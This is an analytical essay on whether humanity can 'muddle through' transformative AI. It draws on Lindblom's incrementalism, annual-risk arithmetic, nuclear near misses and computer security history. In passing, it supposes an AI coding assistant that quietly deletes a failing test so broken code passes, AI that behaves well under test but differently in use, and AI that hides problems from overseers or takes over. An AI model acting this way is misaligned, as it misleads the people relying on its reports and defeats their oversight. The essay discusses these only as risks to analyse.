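# Muddling through the arrival of transformative AI, with neither lasting success nor permanent catastrophe

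## What muddling through means, and what would count as a decisive outcome

Muddling through is the possibility that humanity gets past the arrival of very powerful AI by making small, reactive corrections, without fully solving the problems AI brings or suffering a failure it can't recover from. Most writing about the long-run effects of AI concentrates on two other outcomes. In one, developers learn to build AI that reliably does what people want, and the benefits are huge and lasting. In the other, humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. In a muddle, AI systems mostly work but sometimes fail badly, and companies and governments keep fixing problems as they appear.

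*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *Superintelligence* is a much higher bar. It means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Much of the disagreement about muddling through is over how quickly the first would lead to the second. The *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It could be slow or fast. A fast takeoff might result from an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI does the research that improves AI, so each advance speeds up the next.

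### What the scenario consists of

The starting point is *partial alignment*. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, so a system can behave as intended in most situations and still fail in some that matter. For example, a programming assistant might do honest work on a thousand tasks, then quietly delete a failing test on the next so that broken code appears to pass.

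People disagree widely about how much safety partial alignment provides. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers no, but adds that partial alignment is "still likely to be catastrophic". The page disputes the hope behind muddling through, that AI will advance in increments and people will be able to correct their mistakes at every step. Yudkowsky and Soares say their worry does not depend on fast progress. They suspect that machine intelligence has thresholds past which abilities jump, but they call this a guess.

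Others have become less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. But the article describes some of the biggest problems as far from solved. The dispute is therefore over whether "mostly aligned" will still be good enough once the systems are much more capable.

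Partial alignment leads to recurring incidents. One reason to expect many of them to be survivable is that AI abilities are uneven. *preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a system can be extremely competent in some domains and very weak in others. Such a system might overestimate its abilities, attempt something harmful and fail. The result would be a "warning shot", a failure that alarms people but leaves them able to respond. The extreme case is *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain control of the world against humans' will.

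In a muddle, people write the rules for AI piece by piece and never produce a complete set. Somebody adds a test after a model fails in a new way, or a legislature bans a use that caused a scandal.

The rest of the definition is that humanity neither suffers a permanent catastrophe nor becomes permanently safe. Either would be a *decisive outcome*, an event after which the long-run future, good or bad, can no longer change much. The bad kind is an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A good kind might be a method that keeps AI of any strength under control, together with institutions that can be relied on to use it.

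An outcome is decisive here if it is permanent, and its size matters little. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would not be decisive if the survivors rebuilt and kept their prospects, but a bloodless agreement that gave all power to one government for ever would be. Muddling through can therefore include disasters as large as that war. A less sweeping notion is *lock-in*, a sharp and lasting reduction in the range of ways some feature of the future could turn out. Muddling through can include a fair amount of lock-in of particular features, as long as the future as a whole remains open.

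### A path or a condition

People who say "we will muddle through" can mean either that a messy period will end in an acceptable outcome, or that the mess will continue and remain survivable for as long as it lasts. *nice ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, an essay arguing against the idea, combines the two meanings. It describes people who hold the idea as imagining that "business continues sort of as usual in a decentralized fashion, just faster", that things get messy, and that the result is okay. The word "result" implies that the muddling ends, but business could also continue without reaching an end point.

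If muddling through describes a path, it can lead to almost any ending. *gradual paths to collective flourishing*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, sketches a good one. It assumes a gradual takeoff and a world with several centres of power, at least for the next few years, and looks for a way to avoid both domination by one actor and competition that erodes what people value. Its goal is "durable" flourishing, so the muddling is meant to end at some point. *Catastrophe through Chaos*, a personal essay by a member of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, describes a bad ending. It presents disorder as the median story of how AI goes wrong, but not as the median story overall, and adds that AI development might plausibly go very well.

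The difference matters because evidence for one reading is often not evidence for the other. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons since 1945, which shows that an unresolved danger can persist for decades but is much weaker evidence that it can persist for centuries. A proof that muddling through cannot last forever would not rule it out as a path, since a path only has to last until something better replaces it.

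### No complete recipe

The classic case for getting by on small corrections, John von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), is older than the debate about AI. Von Neumann, a mathematician and computer pioneer, was serving on the US Atomic Energy Commission when *Fortune* magazine published the essay. People remember it for its conclusion, which he reaches by ruling out the alternatives.

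Von Neumann argues that until the twentieth century, industrial societies had room to expand, which acted as a safety factor. Faster machines and communications mostly made large undertakings bigger rather than quicker, because human reaction times and habits set the pace. The tensions these undertakings caused could spread over more territory and larger political units. This cannot continue once undertakings span the whole earth. Nuclear weapons already affected the whole globe, and he expected deliberate climate control to do so within decades.

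Von Neumann then argues that banning the dangerous technologies would fail, because useful and harmful techniques are too close together to separate for long. Even military secrecy lasts perhaps half a decade. A ban would also need worldwide enforcement, and an authority able to provide it would be a sign that the international problem was already solved. He thinks abolishing war would be better, but the revulsion that followed the First World War did not survive a serious political crisis twenty years later, and he doubts that practical reasons alone will keep people from war. That leaves "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Any safety is relative, he says, and "to ask in advance for a complete recipe would be unreasonable."

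Von Neumann's essay makes a strong argument against waiting for a master plan, but it gives much weaker grounds for confidence. Its approach depends on people continuing to make correct decisions, and it doesn't explain why they would. Its most hopeful evidence is that the human species has come through similar tests before, "after varying amounts of trouble", but only a species that had come through could observe this. Von Neumann also leaves open whether the adjustments can come fast enough. The essay discusses human reaction times, which kept the pace of events steady, but AI that does research and makes decisions faster than people would remove that limit.

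### What small steps need in order to work

Four years later, the political scientist Charles Lindblom described muddling through as a method, which von Neumann had not done. Lindblom's *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) contrasts two ways of making policy. In the comprehensive or "root" method, officials first settle their values, then search for the best means to them, using theory to analyse every relevant factor. In the "branch" method, which Lindblom also calls successive limited comparisons, officials take a handful of policies that differ slightly from the present one and from each other, compare only the differences, pick one, and repeat the process. They choose values and policies together. The University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?*, a page of course notes on the article, explains that a good policy under the root method is the best means to an agreed end, while under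 the branch method it is one that people can agree on, even if they disagree about what it is for.

Lindblom's example is juvenile delinquency. No one understands how education, housing, employment, race relations and policing combine to produce it, which a comprehensive plan would require. But an official choosing between two procedures for juvenile courts can look at what happened after similar changes in the past. Lindblom sees policy as "made and re-made endlessly".

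Lindblom gives four reasons why a succession of small changes avoids "serious lasting mistakes". Policymakers have learned from earlier steps what similar steps are likely to do. They don't need to make big jumps that would require predictions beyond anyone's knowledge. Each new step tests the predictions behind the last one, and they can often correct a past error fairly quickly.

These reasons double as a list of requirements, and AI puts pressure on each of them:

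- **Small steps.** Experience with the last AI system has to be a fair guide to the next. In a slow takeoff it may well be; in an intelligence explosion, the system that matters could be very unlike anything that people have already handled.
- **Feedback.** The results of a step have to show up, and be read correctly, before the next one. An AI system that behaves well under test and differently in use corrupts the feedback.
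- **Reversible errors.** This is the requirement that an existential catastrophe breaks by definition. Trial and error has nothing to offer against an error that ends the trials.

The last requirement may not hold even in ordinary politics. Pal (2011), in *Assessing incrementalism*, objects that Lindblom never distinguished remedying a decision from reversing it, and that small decisions are often hard to undo because institutions and habits form around them. Lindblom later gave the example of a traffic engineer introducing one-way streets, but Pal notes that even a one-way street gains defenders, and that going back, even one step at a time, gets harder as decisions accumulate. With AI, muddling through could therefore end without anyone deciding to end it. A society might hand over one task after another to AI systems, each time for sensible reasons, and find that it could no longer take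 any of them back.

Pal also questions whether limited knowledge makes leaders cautious. An official who does not understand a problem but needs to look decisive may well take a large gamble. In Lindblom's account, competition among many interests keeps the steps small, and every important value has some group to defend it. That protection is missing where power is concentrated or where no group defends a value.

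Lindblom claimed only that muddling through usually beats the alternatives for complex problems. He acknowledged that it has no built-in safeguard for all relevant values, that it can miss excellent policies because past policy steps do not suggest them, and that policies made this way will still be "as foolish as they are wise".

Later assessments of that claim are mixed. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, calls the article "a spent intellectual force", despite its more than 8,000 citations. The evidence for its critical half, that people cannot analyse everything and that conflicting preferences shape policy, has become stronger since 1959. The constructive half has nearly vanished as a single strategy, but its components are thriving in fields such as computer science and operations research, where people search near an existing solution, adapt it over repeated rounds and draw on many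 minds. Bendor adds that they often combine these habits with optimisation, which belongs to the comprehensive method Lindblom was attacking.

Lindblom's critique of planning could be entirely sound, and muddling through could still fail. People who defend muddling through by pointing out that nobody can plan for transformative AI are probably right about planning, but it does not follow that small corrections will be enough. The University of Utah notes suggest a more deliberate way to muddle through, by building measurements and review dates into each policy and choosing steps that leave more options open later.

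### Why the usual categories do not hold it

Muddling through is also hard to place in the standard classification of long-run futures. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four types. On a *status quo* trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is now into the distant future. On a *catastrophe* trajectory, one or more events significantly harm it. On a *technological transformation* trajectory, radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course. On an *astronomical* trajectory, it expands beyond its home planet.

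A muddle through transformative AI has features of several of these. It resembles the status quo in how people govern, since they go on bargaining and amending as before, but the definition of the status quo excludes radical change such as transformative AI. It may include catastrophes from which civilisation recovers. Technological transformation is probably the closest fit, though it covers any such change of course, whether or not anyone has settled where it leads. Expansion into space could happen during a muddle or never. Baum and colleagues say that some scenarios belong to more than one class, and that "status quo" is fuzzy, since it could mean continuity in the state of the world, in its trends, or in how the trends change.

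The paper concludes that the status quo is unlikely to persist, and that civilisation will probably "either die out or transform". The Sun will make the earth uninhabitable in between a few hundred million and a few billion years, and major extinctions have been frequent enough that the present civilisation would be unlikely to last that long anyway. Farming and industry have already remade human life, and technology is still changing rapidly. The paper considers that it may be underestimating how long the present order will last, but replies that people living inside an order are at least as likely to overestimate how long it will last.

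This finding is persuasive on a scale of a million or a trillion years. But a muddle that lasted two centuries and then ended well would be very short on that scale. The finding is therefore evidence against muddling through as a lasting condition, but has little bearing on muddling through as a path to a later outcome. It also doesn't include the probability that things go irreparably wrong in the meantime, which is what a person living through a muddle would most want to know.

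### The arithmetic of annual risk

*Annual risk* is the probability that an irrecoverable catastrophe happens in a given year, if none has happened before. Call it r₁ in the first year, r₂ in the second, and so on. To last n years, humanity has to get through each of them in turn, so the chance of lasting is

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ).

An annual risk that sounds tolerable can add up to a large one over a century. If the risk is a constant 1% a year, the chance of lasting 100 years is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance falls below 50% after 69 years, and over a thousand years it is about 1 in 23,000.

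Suppose the risk is 1% a year for the first decade and then halves every decade. The first ten years contribute 10 percentage points of risk, the next ten contribute 5, then 2.5, and the total never passes 20. When the yearly risks are small, the chance of never failing is close to *e* raised to minus the total, here *e*^(−0.2), or about 82%. The chance of lasting a century is the same to the nearest percent, because almost all the risk comes early.

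The cases in between are less comfortable:

| Annual risk | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| Constant at 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| Starts at 1%, halves every decade, then sticks at 0.1% | 78% | 32% | 0 |
| 1% in the first decade, a half of that in the second, a third in the third, and so on | 75% | 59% | 0 |
| Starts at 1%, halves every decade without end | 82% | 82% | 82% |

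A lasting muddle is safe only if annual risk keeps falling, and falls fast enough that the yearly risks add up to a finite total. In the fourth row it falls too slowly, so the row still ends at zero, though only after an extremely long time. The third row may be the most realistic worry. In that case, institutions learn for a few decades and fix the worst problems, but then stop improving at a level of risk that looks fine in any single year. AI also makes progress harder to sustain because new capabilities bring new ways to fail, so risk falls only while corrections outpace the new dangers.

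Muddling through is easier if it only has to last until somebody finds a lasting solution, because success can then be likely even if the annual risk of catastrophe never falls. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of irrecoverable catastrophe and a 4% chance of a lasting solution. The muddle then lasts 20 years on average, and the chance that it ends in catastrophe is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. That chance depends on the ratio of the annual risk to the annual chance of a solution, so a society could improve its prospects by raising the chance of a solution as well as by reducing the risk.

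All of this assumes that the annual risk is known, which it never is. Someone who thinks the true figure is equally likely to be a constant 1% or a constant 0.1% should, after a century without catastrophe, be about 71% confident in the lower figure. Their average estimate then drops from 0.55% a year to 0.36%, even though the risk itself hasn't changed. A long period without catastrophe may mean that the risk is shrinking, that it was always small, or that it stayed at 1% and we were fairly lucky. Anyone reassured by the decades without nuclear war since 1945 has to work out which of these explains them.

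## Nuclear weapons since 1945

The history of nuclear weapons is the closest thing to a real test of muddling through. The weapons could end civilisation and nobody has abolished them, but nobody has used one in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. Nine states now have them. The one attempt at a complete solution failed in its first year, and governments have mostly improvised since.

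### One plan, then many patches

In March 1946 a committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make bomb material. The committee did not think inspectors could police plants run by national governments, because much of the work is the same for a power station as for a bomb. Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations that June, adding penalties that no state could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. Neither side gave way, and the plan failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

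Both governments relied on deterrence instead. Neither side gains by attacking first if the other can still retaliate, so both spread their weapons among bombers, buried missiles and submarines that no first strike could destroy together. Deterrence also requires that these forces be ready to fire within minutes but never fire by mistake, and it is hard to meet both requirements.

Most of the corrections came after a scare. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours, and the following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline". That August, they and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but continued testing underground. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five that had already tested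 promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The first limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, and real cuts began in the late 1980s. The world's stock of warheads fell from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,187 in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook.

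Nuclear arms control resembles the muddling through that Lindblom described. Each agreement dealt with one part of the problem and left the rest for later, and some parts were never dealt with. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. A complete ban on test explosions, agreed in 1996, has not entered into force. Nine states have yet to ratify it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026).

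### Arms control after New START

Partial fixes can also lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian long-range arsenals, took effect in 2011. According to The Kyiv Independent, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all. Verification broke down before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2023 Russia suspended both inspections and data exchange, though it said it would keep to the limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

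In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's limits informally for another year. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply. President Trump then called for a better treaty, China refused to join disarmament talks "at this stage", and Russia said it would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). But hours after the expiry, the United States and Russia agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue that had lapsed in 2021 (The Moscow Times, 2026).

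In May the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. SIPRI expects the long fall in warhead numbers to reverse, because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while states deploy new ones faster. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other state, and France has ordered an increase in its arsenal. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on missiles kept at high alert.

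American doctrine is also changing, and the overall effect is hard to judge. The Pentagon plans to put more weight on tactical weapons and limited nuclear strikes, and perhaps less on the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) points out that putting less weight on destroying enemy nuclear forces could remove a reason for an arms race, but the shift toward tactical weapons and limited strikes could leave the United States relying more on threats to start a nuclear war.

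On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a line Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on 41 years earlier (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls this useful but "woefully insufficient". The three countries have held a formal nuclear dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results on disarmament.

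As of December 2026, the two largest nuclear arsenals are under no binding limits, and nobody is negotiating any. Countries have had eighty-one years of practice at managing nuclear weapons, but their corrections have not been permanent. The annual risk of nuclear war may have fallen for decades and may now be rising again.

### Three near misses

*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London institute Chatham House, lists thirteen occasions between 1962 and 2002 when somebody came close to using nuclear weapons. Four date from October and November 1962. Three came after the Soviet Union dissolved, two of them between India and Pakistan. The list covers only publicly known incidents, and very little is public about China or North Korea.

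On 27 October 1962, American ships and aircraft were hunting Soviet diesel submarines around Cuba, each of which carried one nuclear torpedo. One of them, B-59, had to surface that night to charge its batteries. When its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower, searchlights shone in his eyes, aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres overhead and cannon fire passed alongside. He thought war had begun. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, reconstructed what happened next from the crew's recollections. Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo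 officer.

The evidence for the popular story that Arkhipov cast the deciding vote against a launch is mixed. Vadim Orlov, who ran the submarine's radio intercept unit, says the captain's outburst happened under water, while American ships were dropping practice depth charges. In his account, which appears in Mozgovoi (2002), *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, Savitsky mastered his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Arkhipov avoided the question in his only known public talk on the subject. It is also unclear whether the captains needed permission to launch. Lewis and Aghlani (2016), in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*, write that all four could launch without asking Moscow, but in an earlier National Security Archive account, a weapons officer on another of the submarines warned his captain that arming the torpedo required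 permission from headquarters. In all these versions, safety depended on a few exhausted men, and in one it also depended on a blocked staircase.

**The NORAD training tape.** On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off and bomber crews went to their aircraft. Officers then checked directly with the radar stations and satellites, found no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes. The procedure worked because the sensors were independent of the computer that had failed. NORAD moved its testing to a separate site. Seven months later a faulty computer chip produced another false warning, and officers had to check the sensors again.

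Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Serpukhov-15 bunker south of Moscow received a satellite warning that the United States had launched a missile, then warnings of four more. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before, and relations with Washington were very poor. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he did not trust the new satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing. He later put his confidence at about fifty-fifty. Investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov could not have launched anything, and his superiors might well have waited for the radars. But if he had reported an attack, they would have had only minutes to act.

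The hotline played no part in any of these incidents. B-59 could not reach Moscow, let alone Washington, and the two false alarms were over before heads of state could usefully have talked. Lewis and colleagues say the popular image of the hotline gives an illusion of communication, and that individuals, often disobeying protocol, have "on several occasions saved the day". They recommend giving leaders more time to decide and involving more people in the decision.

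### Luck or good design

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used American nuclear forces to test two theories about dangerous organisations. The first holds that an organisation can be extremely reliable if its leaders put safety first, build in backups, train people well and learn from mistakes. The second, which the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", holds that serious accidents are eventually inevitable in systems with complex interactions and little slack. Sagan expected the first theory to do well because the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful. But he found many dangerous incidents that outsiders had never heard about, and concluded that the second theory fitted better.

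One false alarm began on the night of 25 October 1962, when a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at neighbouring bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin it was wired wrongly and sounded the signal to take off. Pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had started. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights. The alarm was a safety device, and Sagan argues that adding such devices also adds new ways for a system to fail.

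His point about learning is a more serious problem for muddling through, because small corrections depend on people finding out what went wrong. Organisations that fear blame tend to hide their failures. The B-59 commanders left the incident out of the draft of their report to Moscow and tried to keep it quiet for almost 40 years, so the Soviet leadership did not know about the mistake and could hardly correct it.

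Bruno Tertrais (2017) disputes that luck played so large a part. In *"On the Brink"—Really?*, he reviews the famous close calls and credits prudence and sound procedures. The NORAD alarm supports him fairly well, Petrov's is arguable, and B-59 supports him least. The same incident can usually be evidence for either view, because a near miss involves both a danger and something that stopped it.

### What 81 quiet years prove

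The alternative is to ignore the incidents and count the years. If the chance of nuclear war is the same each year, the chance of 81 quiet years is easy to work out:

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 3% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 1.6% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is very hard to reconcile with a yearly chance of 5%, and at 3% it would have taken a good deal of luck. It is easily consistent with a yearly chance of 1%, and only about twice as likely at 0.1%, so it does little to distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

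The estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. Someone who begins by treating every yearly chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely should now expect about 1.2% a year. Another standard starting assumption, which gives more weight to chances near 0 or 100%, gives 0.6%. Neither estimate uses any information about missiles or politics.

The annual risk has also varied. Kennedy later put the odds of war in October 1962 at between one in three and even. If one in three was right for nuclear war, and every other year carried a risk of 0.3%, the chance of no nuclear war since 1945 would be 52%, almost exactly what a constant annual risk of 0.8% would give. We can't distinguish these two histories by counting years without nuclear war, though they imply very different risks for 2027. The count also doesn't reflect changes in conditions, such as the expiry of a treaty.

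Researchers have tried to do better by breaking the problem into steps. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*, the cryptographer Martin Hellman (2008) looked at a single route to war, a crisis like the Cuban one. He counted three events in fifty years that could have led to such a crisis, one of which did, giving a rate of 2% a year. He then guessed a 10% to 50% chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same chance that the first use leads to full-scale war. Multiplying these gives a 0.02% to 0.5% chance of full-scale war per year from that route alone. Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler (2013) modelled another route, in which Russia or the United States launches because of a false alarm, and got roughly 1% a year in the middle of a very wide range.

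*A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out fourteen routes to nuclear war and collects 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. It presents this as a first step towards estimating the total probability, which it does not calculate. That seems right, because a total would require the probability that the last safeguard fails on each route, and since that safeguard has never failed, the figure would have to be a guess.

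These are all estimates of the chance of nuclear war, which is much more likely than irrecoverable catastrophe. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, specialists gave a median 8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, but only about 0.5% that they would cause extinction. Skilled general forecasters put the chances at 4% and less than 0.1%. So humanity would probably survive most of the nuclear disasters the world has avoided since 1945, and the record of avoiding them is weaker evidence about disasters it would not survive.

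### The anthropic shadow

A quiet past is also an unreliable guide to safety, because nobody is left to study the history of a world in which everyone died. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) named this effect the *anthropic shadow*. Survivors will find too few catastrophes of the deadliest kinds in their own past, whatever the true rate.

Let P be the chance that a disaster happens during some period, and Q the chance that it leaves no observers if it does. Among the worlds that still have somebody in them, the share with the disaster in their past is

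P(1 − Q) ÷ (1 − PQ).

If a disaster strikes half of all worlds and destroys 90% of those it strikes, only about 9% of the surviving worlds have had it. Their historians would think it rare. If it destroys every world it strikes, no surviving world has had it, so its absence from their histories gives survivors no information about how likely it was.

The anthropic shadow is probably small for nuclear war. If the chance of war were 1% a year, war would be 56% likely over 81 years, and 44% of worlds would avoid it. If a war had a 10% chance of leaving nobody alive, 47% of the worlds that still had people would have avoided war. This difference barely changes the table above. There has also been no small nuclear war, which nearly everyone would have survived.

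Philosophers also dispute whether survivors should discount their survival as evidence in this way. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could never have observed being dead, but should still suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. On this view, survival is ordinary evidence of low risk, even when Q is 100%. The unresolved question is whether to take one's own existence as given before weighing the evidence. It matters much more for AI takeover than for nuclear war, because some versions of a takeover would leave no one to record it.

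### How far the comparison carries to AI

Several things that made nuclear weapons manageable are missing or weaker with AI. Bomb material is scarce and hard to make, which has kept the number of nuclear-armed states to nine and given inspectors a physical material to track. The technology also settled early. Thermonuclear bombs and long-range missiles both existed by the end of the 1950s, and most later work has refined them, so a rule written in 1963 still made sense in 1983. AI systems can change a great deal between when a rule is drafted and when it takes effect.

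A warhead also has no aims. Every near miss described above ended because people had time to look again at the situation and nothing in it was working against them. The torpedo stayed in its tube while Savitsky and Arkhipov argued, and the sunlight that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm was not a deliberate deception. An AI system that pursued its own goals might try to hide a problem from its overseers, or act before they had finished arguing about it.

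The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be that the nuclear record is one of states not using their weapons. Under deterrence, states leave the weapons unused and lose little by doing so. AI is valuable only when people use it, so a comparable record would require billions of uses to go tolerably well.

Those who find the comparison useful reply that AI also depends on scarce inputs. Training the most capable systems takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which a few factories make with machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The chips sit in data centres that draw as much power as a city and are easy to see from orbit. Governments could count chips much as inspectors count centrifuges. This argument is good for training but weaker once a model has been trained. Unlike plutonium, a trained model can be copied, and a thief could run it on far less hardware than it took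 to make. Better methods also keep lowering the amount of hardware that a given level of ability requires.

A choke point also works only if rival governments agree to use it. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Governments agreed in similarly general terms in 1946, when uranium was scarce and only one country had the bomb, but the plan still failed because they could not agree on who would give up what first.

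## Computer security since 1988

The history of computer security, unlike the nuclear record, covers a dangerous technology that billions of people use every day. Nobody ever made networked computers safe, but people still moved their banks and hospitals onto them and dealt with break-ins as they came. Because small failures happen all the time, it is also possible to see how people correct them.

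### The Morris worm and the routine that followed

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It broke in by exploiting flaws in common programs and guessing passwords. It deleted nothing, but Morris had misjudged how often it should copy itself onto machines that already had it, and the copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use. It reached perhaps 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet, though that figure was always a rough guess. A friend of Morris sent out an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so disrupted that the message arrived too late to help. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and circulated fixes within about a day.

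Within weeks of the Morris worm in November 1988, the US Defense Department's research agency was funding an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. Over the following decades, a routine developed for handling software flaws. Researchers who find a flaw usually report it privately to the software's maker, who often gets about 90 days to release a patch before the details become public. A shared catalogue, started in 1999, gives each known flaw a number. It gained more than 40,000 entries in 2024.

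Other parts of the routine only limit the damage from a failure, without repairing anything. US law caps a credit card holder's loss from fraud at $50, so banks bear most of the rest and have a good reason to catch fraud. The Nilson Report, a trade newsletter, puts card fraud worldwide at around seven cents per $100 spent. Backups let a company rebuild its systems, and insurance spreads the cost.

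### Odlyzko's argument

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko defended this patchwork in *Cybersecurity Is Not Very Important* (2019), which Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven't destroyed America* (2019) excerpts at length. Experts had warned for decades of a "digital Pearl Harbor" unless engineers rebuilt computer systems from the ground up. Nobody rebuilt them, many organisations skipped even simple protections, and no cyber-attack did damage on the scale of Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico. Odlyzko concluded that accountants had been right to refuse to spend more on security, and that the "muddle through" approach would continue and be good enough.

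Odlyzko had given most of the reasons earlier, in *Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (2010), which starts from the fact that computers are tied to a physical world of laws, institutions and people who know each other. Forging a signature on a fax is easy but can seldom do serious harm, because the fax is one part of a deal that also involves meetings, phone calls and bank transfers. A clever thief still needs accomplices to launder the money, and each one adds a chance of a stupid mistake. Attackers also leave traces and have limited time, so many weaknesses that experts have long known about go unused. Where computers make things dangerously fast, people can slow them down, for example by adding a paper record to electronic voting.

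In an interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Odlyzko added that criminals almost always want to steal data or money without destroying the systems they steal from. He also thought that patches generally make software more reliable as they accumulate, even though programmers still hadn't eliminated buffer overruns, a type of flaw the Morris worm had exploited three decades earlier.

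Odlyzko thought a disaster would almost surely come, and that people should weigh it against hurricanes, wars and financial crashes, which they also survive. The security writer Bruce Schneier is far less relaxed about the same history. *What Will It Take?* (Schneier, 2023) describes his decades of waiting for an incident big enough to make legislators act. Chinese military hackers took highly personal records of about 22 million Americans in 2015, and even that was not enough. Odlyzko takes the lack of reform as a sign that the harm was tolerable, while Schneier thinks politicians are neglecting a problem that engineers could fix.

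Odlyzko has the stronger argument about catastrophe. A giant cyber disaster would leave plenty of witnesses, so the anthropic shadow hardly distorts the record, and thousands of attacks a year test the defences. But the record covers only attackers who worked under the frictions he describes.

### NotPetya

The most costly cyberattack so far began on 27 June 2017. Russian military intelligence hid a destructive program, NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid the ransom could not recover their files. Three months earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the main flaw that NotPetya used.

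The White House put the total damage from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at about $10 billion. The drug maker Merck lost about $870 million, FedEx about $400 million and the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, but only because one copy of the data that ran its network had survived in Ghana, where a power cut had knocked the server offline.

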